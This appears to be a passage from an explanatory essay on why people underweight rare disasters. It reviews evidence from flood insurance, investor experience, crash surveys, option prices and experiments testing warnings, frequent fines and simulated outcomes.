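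In the terms of the experiments, this is sampling error on the scale of a whole society. The usual remedy for underweighting, showing people the true frequency, cannot work when nobody has observed it. Matthews and colleagues also worry about disasters that nobody has listed, such as a cyclone that arrives during a heatwave so severe that people cannot evacuate. They propose starting from an outcome, say a million deaths, and working backwards to physically possible combinations of weather that could cause it.

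### Cost, relief, distrust and ignorance

People may go without protection for reasons unrelated to how much weight they give rare events, such as cost. Cost could explain why few people buy flood insurance, but not why purchases rise after a flood and then fall, because the federal programme does not raise a household's premium after a flood and average rates were nearly constant in real terms. In Georgia, demand responded fairly weakly to price, so modest discounts would probably not have insured many more homes.

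Expected public relief could also explain why some households go without flood insurance, since Americans can get low-interest loans and cash for temporary housing after a declared disaster. People who have just seen the government help should expect help next time, but they buy more insurance. Part of the rise could come from a federal rule that requires some recipients of disaster aid to take out flood insurance. That rule cannot explain the increase among television viewers whose own communities stayed dry.

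Some evidence supports the explanation that people simply don't know their risk. In a 2026 survey around the Bay of Fundy in Canada, *Using climax thinking to understand psychological drivers of attitudes*, only 20% of respondents had seen a flood map of their area, although 90% were worried about climate change. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), public support for spending on preparedness grows when people learn what it saves. However, Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) found signs of adverse selection in American flood insurance: households are more likely to buy it when their risk is higher than their premium reflects, so they must know something about their risk that the premium leaves out.

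Newcomers may also not know about floods before they arrived, and Gallagher could not fully separate this from forgetting. Insurance purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers. But if newcomers drove the pattern, counties with many arrivals should have reacted more strongly to a flood, and they did not. A simulation in which 5.5% of residents moved each year, and nobody knew of floods before they arrived, could reproduce the rise and fall without any forgetting.

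Distrust of warnings is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most at risk from Mount Vesuvius, despite warnings from volcanologists and cash offers to move. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that the warnings have less effect because of the decades without an eruption since 1944. But residents who doubted the scientists, or who had jobs and family nearby, would also stay. In New Jersey, disbelief in the forecast is a less likely explanation, since people overestimated the chance of hurricane winds.

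A real flood brings damage, aid, news coverage and new rules all at once, so insurance records cannot show which of them changed people's insurance purchases. Cai and Song (2016), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions*, avoided this problem by having people play insurance games in which the number of simulated disasters varied at random. A simulated disaster destroys nothing and brings no aid, so any difference it makes to later purchases must come from the experience itself.

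## Evidence from markets and investors on economic crashes

Someone who starts investing after the last crash can read about it but did not experience it, like someone who moves to a river after the last flood. A common claim about finance is that long calm periods make people careless. On this view, investors buy riskier assets, lenders accept weaker borrowers and regulators see less need for safeguards, so few of them are prepared when a crash comes.

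Hertwig and Erev argue that before the 2008 crisis, financial experts and homeowners behaved as if a housing collapse would not happen, perhaps because they judged the risk by what they had seen over time. Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018) add in *Experience and description* that people find it hard to learn from a disaster that could have happened but did not, because they have to imagine it.

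The crisis itself cannot confirm this because it has other possible causes, including, as Hertwig and Erev mention, bankers' strong incentives to take risks. If a lender plays the rare-loss gamble but keeps the gains of 1 and leaves the loss of 10 to shareholders or taxpayers, the gamble is worth 0.9 a round to the lender. The lender will then take it even with a perfectly accurate view of the risk, and an observer could not distinguish this lender from one who has forgotten that crashes happen.

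### Investors who lived through poor returns

Household surveys allow a better test than a single crisis because they cover many people with different pasts. Malmendier and Nagel (2009), in *Depression Babies*, asked whether people who have lived through bad markets take less financial risk afterwards, as people often say of the generation that grew up in the 1930s. They used the Survey of Consumer Finances, which records what American households own, and calculated an "experienced" stock return for each household. *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes this measure as a weighted average of past returns.

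The published version of *Depression Babies* covers 1960 to 2007. People who had experienced low stock returns over their lives reported less willingness to take financial risks, were less likely to own stocks, and were more pessimistic about future returns. Those who owned stocks put a smaller share of their liquid assets into them. People who had experienced low bond returns were less likely to own bonds. The comparisons control for age, calendar year and household characteristics, so the pattern does not simply reflect older people being more careful.

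Recent returns had the strongest effect, but returns from early in life still mattered decades later. If the weights on past returns fall in a straight line from last year back to zero at birth, last year makes up 6.7% of a 30-year-old's average and 3.3% of a 60-year-old's. If stocks lose 40% that year instead of gaining 7%, the younger person's average drops by 3.1 percentage points and the older person's by 1.6. Young people should therefore react more to the latest boom or slump. Malmendier and Nagel use their results to explain why relatively few young households owned stocks in the early 1980s, after a poor decade, and relatively many did in the late 1990s, after a boom. Many young investors had therefore bought shortly before prices began a long fall in 2000.

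These results show that people rely on the returns they have lived through, although anyone can look up the longer record. They are weaker evidence about rare events, because the measure is an average over all years, and ten years of mediocre returns can lower it as much as one crash. People of the same generation also share experiences other than stock returns, so someone who grew up in the 1930s may avoid stocks because of a parent's unemployment or a failed bank.

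### Living through a crash or seeing it on a chart

In *Description and experience*, Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2016) randomly assigned people to a crash to avoid differences between generations. In their first experiment, 200 people divided an imaginary €100 each month between a cash account that paid 0.25% a month and a stock fund. The fund followed the real monthly returns of the main Spanish stock index from 1999 to 2013, with the dates disguised. The index fell 57% between 1999 and 2002 and 52% between 2007 and 2009. Participants earned between about €7 and €9, depending on how well they invested.

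Lejarraga and colleagues compared four groups from month 100, around the start of the second of two crashes. One group had invested since the first month and experienced both crashes. Another had started in month 40, after the first crash. The other two started in month 100 and saw a chart of earlier prices, which included the first crash for one group and began after it for the other.

A second experiment, with 161 people, inverted the price changes, so the crashes became booms. A third repeated the first but matched the groups' starting wealth, because people who had lived through the crash had less money left to invest. The table shows the average share that people held in stocks from month 100.

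| Early event | Lived through it | Invested only after it | Saw it on a chart | Saw a chart without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 22.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
| Boom | 24.8% | 16.2% | 29.3% | 27.3% |
| Crash, wealth matched | 22.4% | 27.5% | 30.5% | 30.0% |

Seeing the crash or boom on a chart made practically no difference. Living through the boom raised the share in stocks by about 9 percentage points. Living through the crash lowered it by about 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval included zero in both crash experiments. The third experiment reused the first one's crash group, so the two are not fully independent. Lejarraga and colleagues note that the people who had missed the first crash held more stocks in 82% of the months. This is weaker support than it sounds because the same people made the choices every month.

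People who invested month by month also held less in stocks than those who saw a chart (24.6% against 37.6% in the first experiment). Experience makes people more willing to take a gamble with a rare loss, but monthly falls in stock prices are not rare. Someone who checks every month sees many small losses that a chart blends into a trend, and people tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains. In 2013, however, Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley found that people took more risk after watching simulated outcomes of an investment than after reading about it. The simulated outcomes did not affect anyone's wealth.

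In all groups, people followed the latest prices. In the first experiment, 91% of participants tended to hold a larger share in stocks after the index rose and a smaller share after it fell. Investors who behave this way will hold the most stocks at the end of a boom. NYU Stern's *Measured Risk vs. Real-World Risk* (2026) describes how South Korea's Kospi index more than tripled on enthusiasm about AI, then fell about 40% in six weeks in June and July, and hundreds of thousands of investors lost money. Such losses do not show whether the buyers had underweighted the chance of a crash or taken a reasonable risk that went badly.

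### Neglected risks

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) explains how banks and investors could create far too many supposedly safe securities by overlooking a single unlikely outcome. Households' attitudes to risk alone cannot explain why such securities collapsed in 2008.

Suppose a bank owns a pool of mortgages whose payoff depends on the economy. Before the mortgages pay out, mildly bad news arrives 50% of the time if growth lies ahead, 60% if a downturn does and 80% if a recession does. Bayes' rule gives the last column.

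| Economy | Pool pays | Chance at first | Chance after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 120 | 85% | 80% |
| Downturn | 80 | 8% | 9% |
| Recession | 40 | 7% | 11% |

Investors want a safe security, so the bank sells claims on the pool that each promise to pay 1. If everyone considered all three outcomes, the bank could sell only 40 claims, because the pool might pay only 40. But people in the model consider only the two most likely outcomes, which at first are growth and a downturn. The pool pays at least 80 in both, so the bank sells 80 claims, and everybody believes they are safe.

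After the bad news, a recession replaces a downturn as the second most likely outcome, and investors consider it for the first time. In a recession, 80 claims would share 40, so each would pay 0.50. The claims are still worth about 0.95 on average, but investors bought them for certainty and, in the model, value them at their worst payment, which is half that of a government bond. They try to sell the claims and buy bonds instead. Banks would pay more than half the price of a bond to buy the claims back, but if they have little cash left, the price falls towards that level.

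The people in this example first give a recession a weight of zero. After the news, its true probability has risen from 7% to 11%, but they give it a weight of about 12%, because they now think only of growth and a recession. The same rule therefore makes them neglect the risk in good times and overreact to it slightly in bad times. The model doesn't require borrowing, although many explanations of financial crises depend on it.

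Gennaioli and colleagues see this sequence in several episodes. In the 2000s, banks turned mortgages into securities with the top credit rating, which low default rates and decades of rising house prices seemed to justify. In the early 1990s, investors held mortgage securities designed to withstand early repayment by homeowners, but then interest rates fell sharply and repayments exceeded any on record. In 2008, a large money market fund lost money on loans to Lehman Brothers, and investors withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds.

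The model assumes that investors neglect unlikely outcomes, so its resemblance to these episodes does not prove that neglect caused them. Gennaioli and colleagues acknowledge that investors before 2007 knew that house prices could fall. Investors were surprised by how fast prices fell and how strongly the top-rated securities depended on them, which the rating agencies' models had largely overlooked. Rules that push banks and insurers towards safe assets could also explain some of the demand for these securities. The model also does not rely on anyone's experience, because it assumes that the outcomes that come to mind are the most probable ones.

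### Investors who expect a crash

Investors' survey answers contradict the idea that calm years make people forget crashes and so consider them unlikely. Since 1989, the economist Robert Shiller has asked wealthy individuals and institutional investors in the United States for the probability of a catastrophic crash in the next six months, like those of October 28, 1929 or October 19, 1987. The US stock market fell 12.8% on the 1929 date and 22.6% on the 1987 date.

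In *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2024) analysed 16,214 survey responses and found that investors put the probability of a crash like those of October 1929 and October 1987 happening within six months at 19.3% on average. Those two crashes fell within the roughly 118 half-years between October 1929 and the end of 1988, a frequency of 1.7%. Over the whole history of the Dow Jones index, the frequency is about 1%. A few very anxious investors do not explain the difference, since Kim (2016), in *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys*, reports a median estimate of 10% for 1989 to 2015. If the true probability had been 19%, about ten such crashes would have been expected in those years, but there were none.

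The survey question might frighten people because it contains the word "catastrophic" and two famous dates. Goetzmann and colleagues gave different versions to 500 people recruited online, and none of the changes moved the average answer by more than about 1.3 percentage points. But every version still asked about a large fall, so the test cannot show how often people would think of a crash unprompted. People may also be bad at expressing small probabilities as numbers, so someone who means "unlikely but possible" may write down 10%.

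Some of the variation in the answers is linked to events outside the stock market. Respondents gave higher crash probabilities after a recent, moderate earthquake nearby, and lower ones after news of a big local lottery win. Kim also reports that negative newspaper articles after a market fall were associated with higher estimates, while positive articles had no effect. These results suggest that people judge the chance of a crash partly by their mood and by what comes easily to mind.

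A more recent survey found the same exaggeration. The investment firm Elm Wealth asked people how likely the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was to fall 30% within 12 months. According to BankingNews, the average answer was 31%, while option prices implied 8%. Elm Wealth (2025) reports that about 820 people revised their estimates after reading an article explaining the 8% figure. Their average fell from 34% to 20%, which was still more than double that figure.

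### What the price of crash insurance can reveal

Survey respondents lose no money if their answers are wrong, so prices might be a better guide to what investors believe. A put option on a stock index pays out if the index is below a set level on a set date. If that level is far below the current one, the option works as insurance against a crash. Historically, this insurance was very expensive. *Understanding Index Option Returns* (Broadie, Chernov and Johannes, 2008) cites a calculation by Oleg Bondarenko in which puts set at the current index level lost 40% a month on average, and puts set far below it lost 95%.

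These losses could mean that buyers greatly overweight crashes, but they could also be a fair reward to the sellers, who have to pay out when everyone else is losing money too. Suppose a contract pays 100 in a crash. Leaving interest aside, its price is

$$\text{price} = w \times m \times 100$$

where $w$ is the weight that investors give to the crash and $m$ is what a dollar is worth to them in a crash compared with an ordinary dollar. People often lose savings and jobs in a crash, so $m$ is probably above 1. If the true probability is 2% and the contract costs 5, the price could mean any of the following.

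| Value of a dollar in a crash ($m$) | Implied weight ($w$) | Compared with the true 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Overweighting |
| 2.5 | 2% | Correct |
| 5 | 1% | Underweighting |

The price reveals only $w$ multiplied by $m$. Even expensive crash insurance is therefore compatible with underweighting, and nobody can observe $m$ directly.

The record is also short. Suppose a crash has a 0.5% chance of happening each month, and a put costs 1 and pays 200 in a crash, so its price equals its average payoff. Over 200 months, about the length of the record that Broadie and colleagues studied, there is a 37% chance of no crash. Buyers would then have lost all the money they spent on puts every month, despite paying a fair price.

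Broadie and colleagues used standard pricing models to simulate many market histories as long as the real record. Actual losses on puts with strike prices far below the index level were not unusual even under the simplest model, which has no sudden crashes and no extra charge for insuring against them. Part of the reason is that fairly priced puts lose money on average, since they pay when stocks fall and stocks tend to rise. A better test, using a combination of options that gains from a large move in either direction, did show a difference that chance could not explain. Option prices implied a volatility of 17% a year, but actual volatility was 15%. Broadie and colleagues could account for the gap by assuming that investors pay extra for protection against sudden jumps, or that they allow for not knowing exactly how risky the market is.

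*Index Option Returns* (Chambers, Foy and colleagues, 2014) re-examined put returns and found that they generally do not fit the pricing models, so the price of crash protection may include a significant premium.

The high price may also have come from the dealers who sold the options. Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025), in *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, constructed "synthetic" options back to 1926 by working out the daily stock market trades that would have imitated a put. If ordinary stock investors especially feared crashes, these synthetic options should have lost more than their exposure to the market explains, but they did not at any time in nearly a century. Traded options did lose more until about 2010, but over the past 15 years the extra loss has been indistinguishable from zero.

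Dew-Becker and Giglio attribute the earlier extra loss to dealers, who had sold more options than they had bought and charged for carrying the risk. As trading became easier and other investors could sell options, the charge disappeared. The argument depends on fairly strong assumptions, including that daily stock prices reflect what investors want. If it is right, the old price of crash insurance is weak evidence of how the average investor weighs a crash.

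Between 2000 and 2020, the crash probability implied by options fell, while the probability investors stated in surveys rose. On average over the period, options implied a 6.2% chance of a fall of at least 15% within six months, close to the historical frequency of such falls. The surveys asked about a crash in a single day, which is much less likely, so the answers should have been below 6.2%, but they were 13.2 percentage points above it.

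### Taleb's bet

Taleb started a hedge fund based on the idea that people underestimate rare disasters, and advised another, according to a column in Insurance Journal. The fund he started closed in 2005. An investor who shares this view can buy crash insurance, lose a little in most months and wait for a crash to cover the losses. This is the reverse of the rare-loss gamble, because the rare outcome is a gain. If people underweight rare gains, they will find the insurance unattractive and sell it too cheaply.

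The historical losses on puts are evidence against the bet, at least for options on the American stock index before 2010. The column also argues that people who held stocks for a long time did much better than those who thought stocks were always overpriced. But the result of a bet on rare events depends on a few days, and the true rate of crashes is hard to estimate from so few of them. If crashes arrive at a constant rate, two in 118 half-years are compatible with any probability between about 0.2% and 6% per half-year. Whether a put is worth its price can depend on where in that range the true probability lies.

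Nobody knows exactly what causes crashes, so theory does little to narrow the range. The column describes a 2007 argument by the economist Martin Weitzman that investors who are unsure how the market works should treat disasters as more likely than the record suggests, and so may seem to fear crashes that never come. The learning rule that Gallagher applied to floods gives a rough size for this effect. Someone who considered every crash rate equally likely beforehand, and then saw two crashes in 118 half-years, should estimate the chance at 3 in 120, or 2.5%. That is above the 1.7% in the record but far below 19%.

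### High fears and low protection

Investors may overestimate the chance of a crash and still own stocks, just as Barron and Yechiam's students overestimated the chance of a rare loss and kept taking the gamble. Someone who truly expected a 19% chance of a 12.8% fall every six months would expect crashes alone to cost about 5% a year, and should be reluctant to own stocks. Still, Goetzmann and colleagues found that people who gave higher crash probabilities were more inclined to sell, so the answers are not meaningless. They compared the estimates with what people said about buying and selling, not with what they owned.

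The people who fear a crash may also be different from those who ignore the risk. Goetzmann and colleagues suggest that excessive fear keeps some people out of the stock market, and they note that their survey respondents don't necessarily set prices. If the most worried investors stay out, those who lend and buy in a boom will mostly be the least worried. A survey could then find widespread fear while banks are selling record amounts of supposedly safe securities.

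Differences over time explain less. Stated crash probabilities rise when markets are turbulent, consistent with the calm-years argument, but they stay well above the option-implied figure even when markets are quiet. So if calm years make people neglect crashes, the neglect appears in their financial decisions rather than in the probabilities they state.

People may also fear one kind of crash and overlook another. Shiller's question describes a sudden collapse in share prices and names two examples, and such descriptions tend to make people take a rare event more seriously. The losses that began in 2007 came from mortgages, and the US stock market never fell as far in one day during that crisis as it had in October 1929. An investor could have thought another crash like the one in 1987 was highly probable and still treated top-rated mortgage securities as being as safe as cash.

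## Experiments that try to change the weight people give

Investors can put the chance of a crash at 19% and still own no protection against one, so an intervention that only raises the probability people state may not protect them. Researchers who want to change behaviour therefore measure choices. Small details of a task can shift these choices. Hotaling and colleagues, for example, found that it matters when people learn what a prize is worth. But it isn't practical to withhold the cost of a flood from householders until the last minute, so most experimenters have tested measures that a government or company could use.

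### Regular reports of a rare danger

Governments publish maps of road accidents, forest-fire risk and terrorist attacks, hoping that people will avoid the danger. In an article for UNSW (2015), the psychologist Ben Newell describes two cases in which publicity may have made people less cautious. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, house sales suggested that buyers lowered their estimate of the risk as they learned where and how often earthquakes happen. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, residents of unaffected areas raised the wave height at which they thought evacuation was justified. Neither case is clear evidence, because Californians may have overestimated the risk beforehand, and the record waves of 2011 may have made lower ones look harmless.

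Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) tested the effect of information alone in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*. They gave 89 students a grid with two areas of 130 buttons each. Pressing a button in the safe area lost the student 2 pence, or 8 pence with probability .005. Pressing one in the risky area lost 1 penny, or 200 pence with probability .005. The average losses were nearly equal, and the payoffs were the same as in the earlier experiment with Israeli students. The odds stayed on the screen for all 200 rounds.

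One group of students saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. In every second round, another group also saw the payoff of one random button in each area, and a third group saw a count of the payoffs from all 130 buttons in each area. Compared with the first group, those who saw one random payoff chose the risky area 39% more, and those who saw the full count chose it 34% more.

The reason is that each report is accurate, but nearly everything in a typical one favours taking the risk. With 130 buttons and a 1-in-200 chance of a large loss on each, 52% of the counts for the risky area contain no large loss, 34% contain one and 14% contain more. Even when two buttons have lost 200, the other 128 have done better than the buttons in the safe area.

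Sampling error cannot explain the result. A student who pressed only risky buttons would get the large loss once in 200 rounds on average, and 37% of such students would never get it. The full counts covered 13,000 outcomes from the risky area, including about 65 large losses. Students who saw these counts had by far the most representative information, yet they underweighted the loss more than students who saw only their own payoffs.

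The gambler's fallacy does not explain it either, since students clearly did not take more risk after a report that included a large loss. They took slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. One large loss had the same effect as several, much as Perfors and Van Dam's participants hardly distinguished between tiny risks of different sizes. The reports also made no difference when the risky area lost 3 pence half the time, so they did not simply encourage risk.

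Two later experiments, with 93 and 70 American students, started everyone deep inside the safe area and reported only on the risky one. Risk taking rose by 16% to 22%. Neither result was clearly significant alone, but together they were just about significant. In the last experiment, the rare loss was 300, which made the risky area about a quarter worse on average, so the extra risk was a mistake. In the others, the extra risk did not lower the students' average payoff.

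In a 2016 experiment by Newell and co-authors, people chose a house in one of three villages in each of 400 rounds. The safe village gave 10 points a round. The other two gave 15, but people lost 541 points if a disaster hit their house. In one of these villages, a disaster struck in one round out of 100 and hit 90% of the houses. In the other, one struck in one round out of ten and hit 9%. Each house in both villages therefore had a .009 risk of being hit per round, and all three villages were equally good on average. For half of the rounds, the loss was instead 819 points, which made the risky villages 25% worse than the safe one.

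Some people learned only about disasters that hit their own house, some about all disasters in their village, and some about disasters in every village. The last group took the most risk. Newell again attributes this to the wider news mostly reminding people that nothing bad has happened.

*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) reports a registered replication of this result with 242 people, which found no increase in risk taking. The original experiments had compared the same two kinds of news, from one village or from all of them, in groups of 60 people, so the replication deserves more trust. It left out the condition in which people learned only about their own house. People in a risky village who received its news already saw its rounds without a disaster, so news from other villages may have added little. The evidence that reports of a rare danger make people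 take more risks therefore comes mainly from the button experiments, which are small.

Liang and colleagues pooled seven experiments with the villages, involving 841 people. Among people whose house was hit, 52% left the village right after their first disaster if it was the rare, widespread kind, compared with 28% if it was the common, scattered kind, although both kinds were equally dangerous to any one house. Over the whole session, people chose the two risky villages about equally often, so the stronger reaction does not seem to have lasted. Far fewer people left after a near miss, in which a disaster hit only their neighbours, than after a direct hit. In two of the experiments, damaged houses stayed red on the map for 50 rounds, but this reminder did not affect how often people chose a risky village.

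Newell recommends that officials replace phrases like "one-in-100-year event" with totals over a period, such as four floods between 1900 and 1949 and ten between 1950 and 2000. The village experiments did not test this advice, but it fits the explanation for the button experiments. Almost every yearly report on a one-in-100-year flood shows no flood, but a total over several decades will often include one.

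Local detail also helps get people's attention. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2026) reports a field experiment with 12,985 Australian homeowners in areas prone to wildfires. Messages that named the homeowner's suburb doubled the share who looked for further information. This does not show that people gave the risk of fire more weight when they decided whether to clear a gutter or buy a pump.

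### Warnings that draw attention to a temptation

Unlike a regular report, a warning advises against something. Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Warning* that even a truthful and useful warning can backfire, because it can draw attention to behaviour that is often rewarding, and people who learn from experience pay too little attention to rare bad outcomes.

A warning can increase the behaviour it is meant to prevent by making more people think of it. If a share $a$ of people think of doing something and a share $c$ of those do it, the rate of the behaviour is $a \times c$. Suppose 10% of visitors to a web page would notice a risky link and 60% of those would click it, so that 6% of all visitors click. If a warning makes everyone notice the link but halves the share of them who click, 30% of visitors click. To bring clicks below the original 6%, the warning would have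 to deter more than 90% of the people who would otherwise click once they noticed the link.

If everyone already has the behaviour in mind, the same warning cuts the rate from 60% to 30%. Erev and colleagues mention texting while driving as a rewarding behaviour, but few drivers need a sign to make them think of it. The attention effect should matter most for temptations that people would otherwise have missed.

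Experience can then undo any caution the warning produced. Someone who recalls five clicks, each with a 5% chance of harm, will recall no harm 77% of the time. If the chance of harm is 40%, this falls to 8%. Erev and colleagues' model therefore predicts that when the chance of a loss is low, people will do what the warning forbids more and more often. Their first experiment, on risky clicks, supported both predictions, and two more experiments extended them to warnings about danger zones and misinformation.

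Other mechanisms can also make a warning backfire. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (*Psychological Science*, 2013) reports that people bought less of a product right after seeing an advertisement that warned of side effects. But when the product would arrive three months later, or when people decided two weeks after seeing the advertisement, the warning made them buy more. They had not used the product in the meantime, so underweighting from experience cannot be the reason. Perhaps the warning made the seller look honest, and that impression lasted longer than the worry about side effects.

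Yechiam and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Greg Barron and co-authors in which describing the odds to people increased the effect of a rare event on their choices, especially if they had little experience to rely on. This is a reason to warn new drivers and new residents early, before a run of uneventful days.

### Changing what usually pays

In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a front panel they could detach to deter thieves. After two weeks, most had stopped detaching it. Workers often skip protective gear even when they overestimate the danger. Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021) cite both cases in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*. They argue that addressing other causes of recklessness, such as social norms and biased information, may not be enough, and suggest that policymakers also make the safe behaviour more rewarding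 on an ordinary day.

They tested this with a game modelled on a pandemic, in which online workers played in groups of four for 60 rounds. The buttons had neutral labels, the screen showed the odds, and after each round everyone saw what every option had paid. In the basic game, players had only the first two options in the table.

| Option | If no other player is reckless | If another player is reckless |
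|---|---|---|
| Reckless | +1 (98%) or −60 (2%), average −0.22 | the same |
| Responsible | 0 for sure | 0 (98%) or −60 (2%), average −1.20 |
| Use an app | +2 (90%) or −19 (10%), average −0.10 | +2 (88%), −19 (10%) or −60 (2%), average −1.34 |

The group does best if everyone is responsible, but players chose the reckless option 91% of the time. This is only partly evidence of underweighting, because once any other player is reckless, recklessness becomes the better choice on average.

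Plonsky and colleagues then added the third option, which represents a health app that gives users quick access to public places but occasionally sends them into quarantine. Whatever the other players do, the app is riskier than the responsible option and worse on average, so a player who maximises average payoffs or dislikes risk should ignore it. But players chose the app 62% of the time, and reckless choices fell to 16%. In a second experiment, players had more time to think, and the basic game also had three buttons, two of them identical. Players made the reckless choice 74% of the time in the basic game and 14% of the time with the app. The two experiments had 312 participants in total.

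The app's popularity is better evidence of underweighting than the recklessness is, because the app usually pays the most but is never the best choice on average. Plonsky and colleagues acknowledge that people might simply have picked the option with the highest possible payoff. In the first experiment, players choosing between the app and the responsible option chose the app 78% of the time two rounds after it had cost 19, compared with 72% two rounds after it had paid 2. That fits the dip after a rare loss in the wavy recency effect.

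The app roughly halved the risk of the loss of 60 in the second experiment, but the players were probably no better off. If they chose independently, their average payoff in the first experiment was about −0.5 a round with the app and −0.3 without it. They gave up the 1 point that recklessness usually earns, and the few reckless players still exposed everyone else to the large loss. The payoffs only roughly represent those in a pandemic, and a larger loss from infection would make the app worthwhile. The game shows that a small, frequent reward can move people away from a dangerous option, even if the alternative is not a good one.

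Researchers have also tested the idea outside the laboratory. In late 2020, managers of an Israeli nursing home asked staff to use a contact-tracing app, but only about 19% did on an average day. Staff had to queue at the entrance for a temperature check and some questions. On the researchers' advice, the managers adopted an app that recorded this information and let its users in through a much shorter queue. Use rose to about 74% and stayed there for the four weeks of available data.

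The study covered one workplace and had no comparison group, so something else that changed in the same weeks could explain the rise in use. But many employees had apparently installed the app earlier without using it, and use rose when the queue changed. The app now saved staff a few minutes every morning, so they had a reason to use it even if they gave infection no more weight than before.

### Small fines often or large fines rarely

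Fines can make the risky option less rewarding on an ordinary day. If Erev is right, small, frequent fines should deter regular offenders better than rare, severe ones, and the small-samples model gives an idea of how much better. Suppose a driver gains 1 from each speeding trip and decides by recalling five earlier trips. Both of the following policies cost the driver an average of 2 in fines per speeding trip, which is more than the driver gains.

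| Policy | Chance of a fine | Fine | Driver speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | 1 in 2 | 4 | 19% |
| Rare and severe | 1 in 20 | 40 | 77% |

Under the severe policy, 77% of five-trip samples contain no fine, so in those samples speeding appears to carry no penalty. Under the mild policy, the driver speeds only if the sample contains at most one fine.

Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, tested the prediction in four studies with 816 students and online workers, who could repeatedly break a rule for gain. When the expected fine was the same, frequent inspections with low fines reduced violations more than rare inspections with high fines. The advantage was greater for people who had broken the rule more often when there was no enforcement.

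The American Technion Society contrasts this with Israel's heavy fine for not wearing a mask during the pandemic, which fits the classic economic view that severe penalties deter. Severe fines are also more likely to meet public opposition. However, the experiments leave out the cost of inspections. An authority that wants to fine people ten times as often has to catch them ten times as often, which a speed camera can do more cheaply than a police officer. The method also works only where someone can observe the careless behaviour. A city can fine a builder for leaving out flood protection, but it can't make small floods more frequent.

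### Simulated years

A simulator can show centuries of outcomes in a few minutes. A person would have to watch 298 simulated years to have a 95% chance of seeing a flood that has a 1% chance each year. Seeing one might help people who do not know that the flood can happen. But they would also see about 295 years without a flood, and the button experiments suggest that a long run of good outcomes can make a known danger seem less important.

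Research on simulated experience has mostly concerned investments. In 2013, Kaufmann and co-authors found that simulated returns lead people to take more risk. Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024) tried to repeat this finding in four online studies with 3,804 people, reported in *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, and found no such effect.

In their second study, the one relevant to disasters, people divided £100 between a deposit, which paid 0.83% per period, and a stock. In each period, the stock had a 2% chance of losing about 70% of its value, which lowered its average return to 0.72%. Half of the people first invested for 20 periods without being told about the stock's returns. Everyone then used one of four tools and invested for 20 periods. The table shows the average share they put in the stock.

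| Tool | New investors | After 20 periods of investing |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 47% | 40% |
| Simulated outcomes, one number at a time | 52% | 54% |
| Simulated outcomes that build up into a chart | 56% | 48% |
| Chart of the possible returns | 53% | 49% |
| None | | 53% |

Neither kind of simulation made people clearly more cautious than no tool. The written description made people modestly more cautious, mostly those who had already invested. This differs from Barron and co-authors' finding that a description works best on people without experience. The description gave the stock's average return and how much it varied, but did not mention the crash, so people may have invested less because they read that the stock paid less than the deposit on average, rather than because they gave more weight to a rare loss.

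Experience with the investment had some effect. About a third of people would experience the crash over 20 periods. People who had already invested put an average of 48% in the stock, compared with 52% for new investors. Among those who had at least half their money in the stock when it crashed, 2.4 times as many reduced their share afterwards as increased it.

Each session took about 15 minutes, so these studies cannot show whether any caution would last until the next day or the next insurance renewal. Cai and Song's insurance games come closer to a real decision because the players were farmers who could later buy actual insurance, and playing the games led more of them to buy it.
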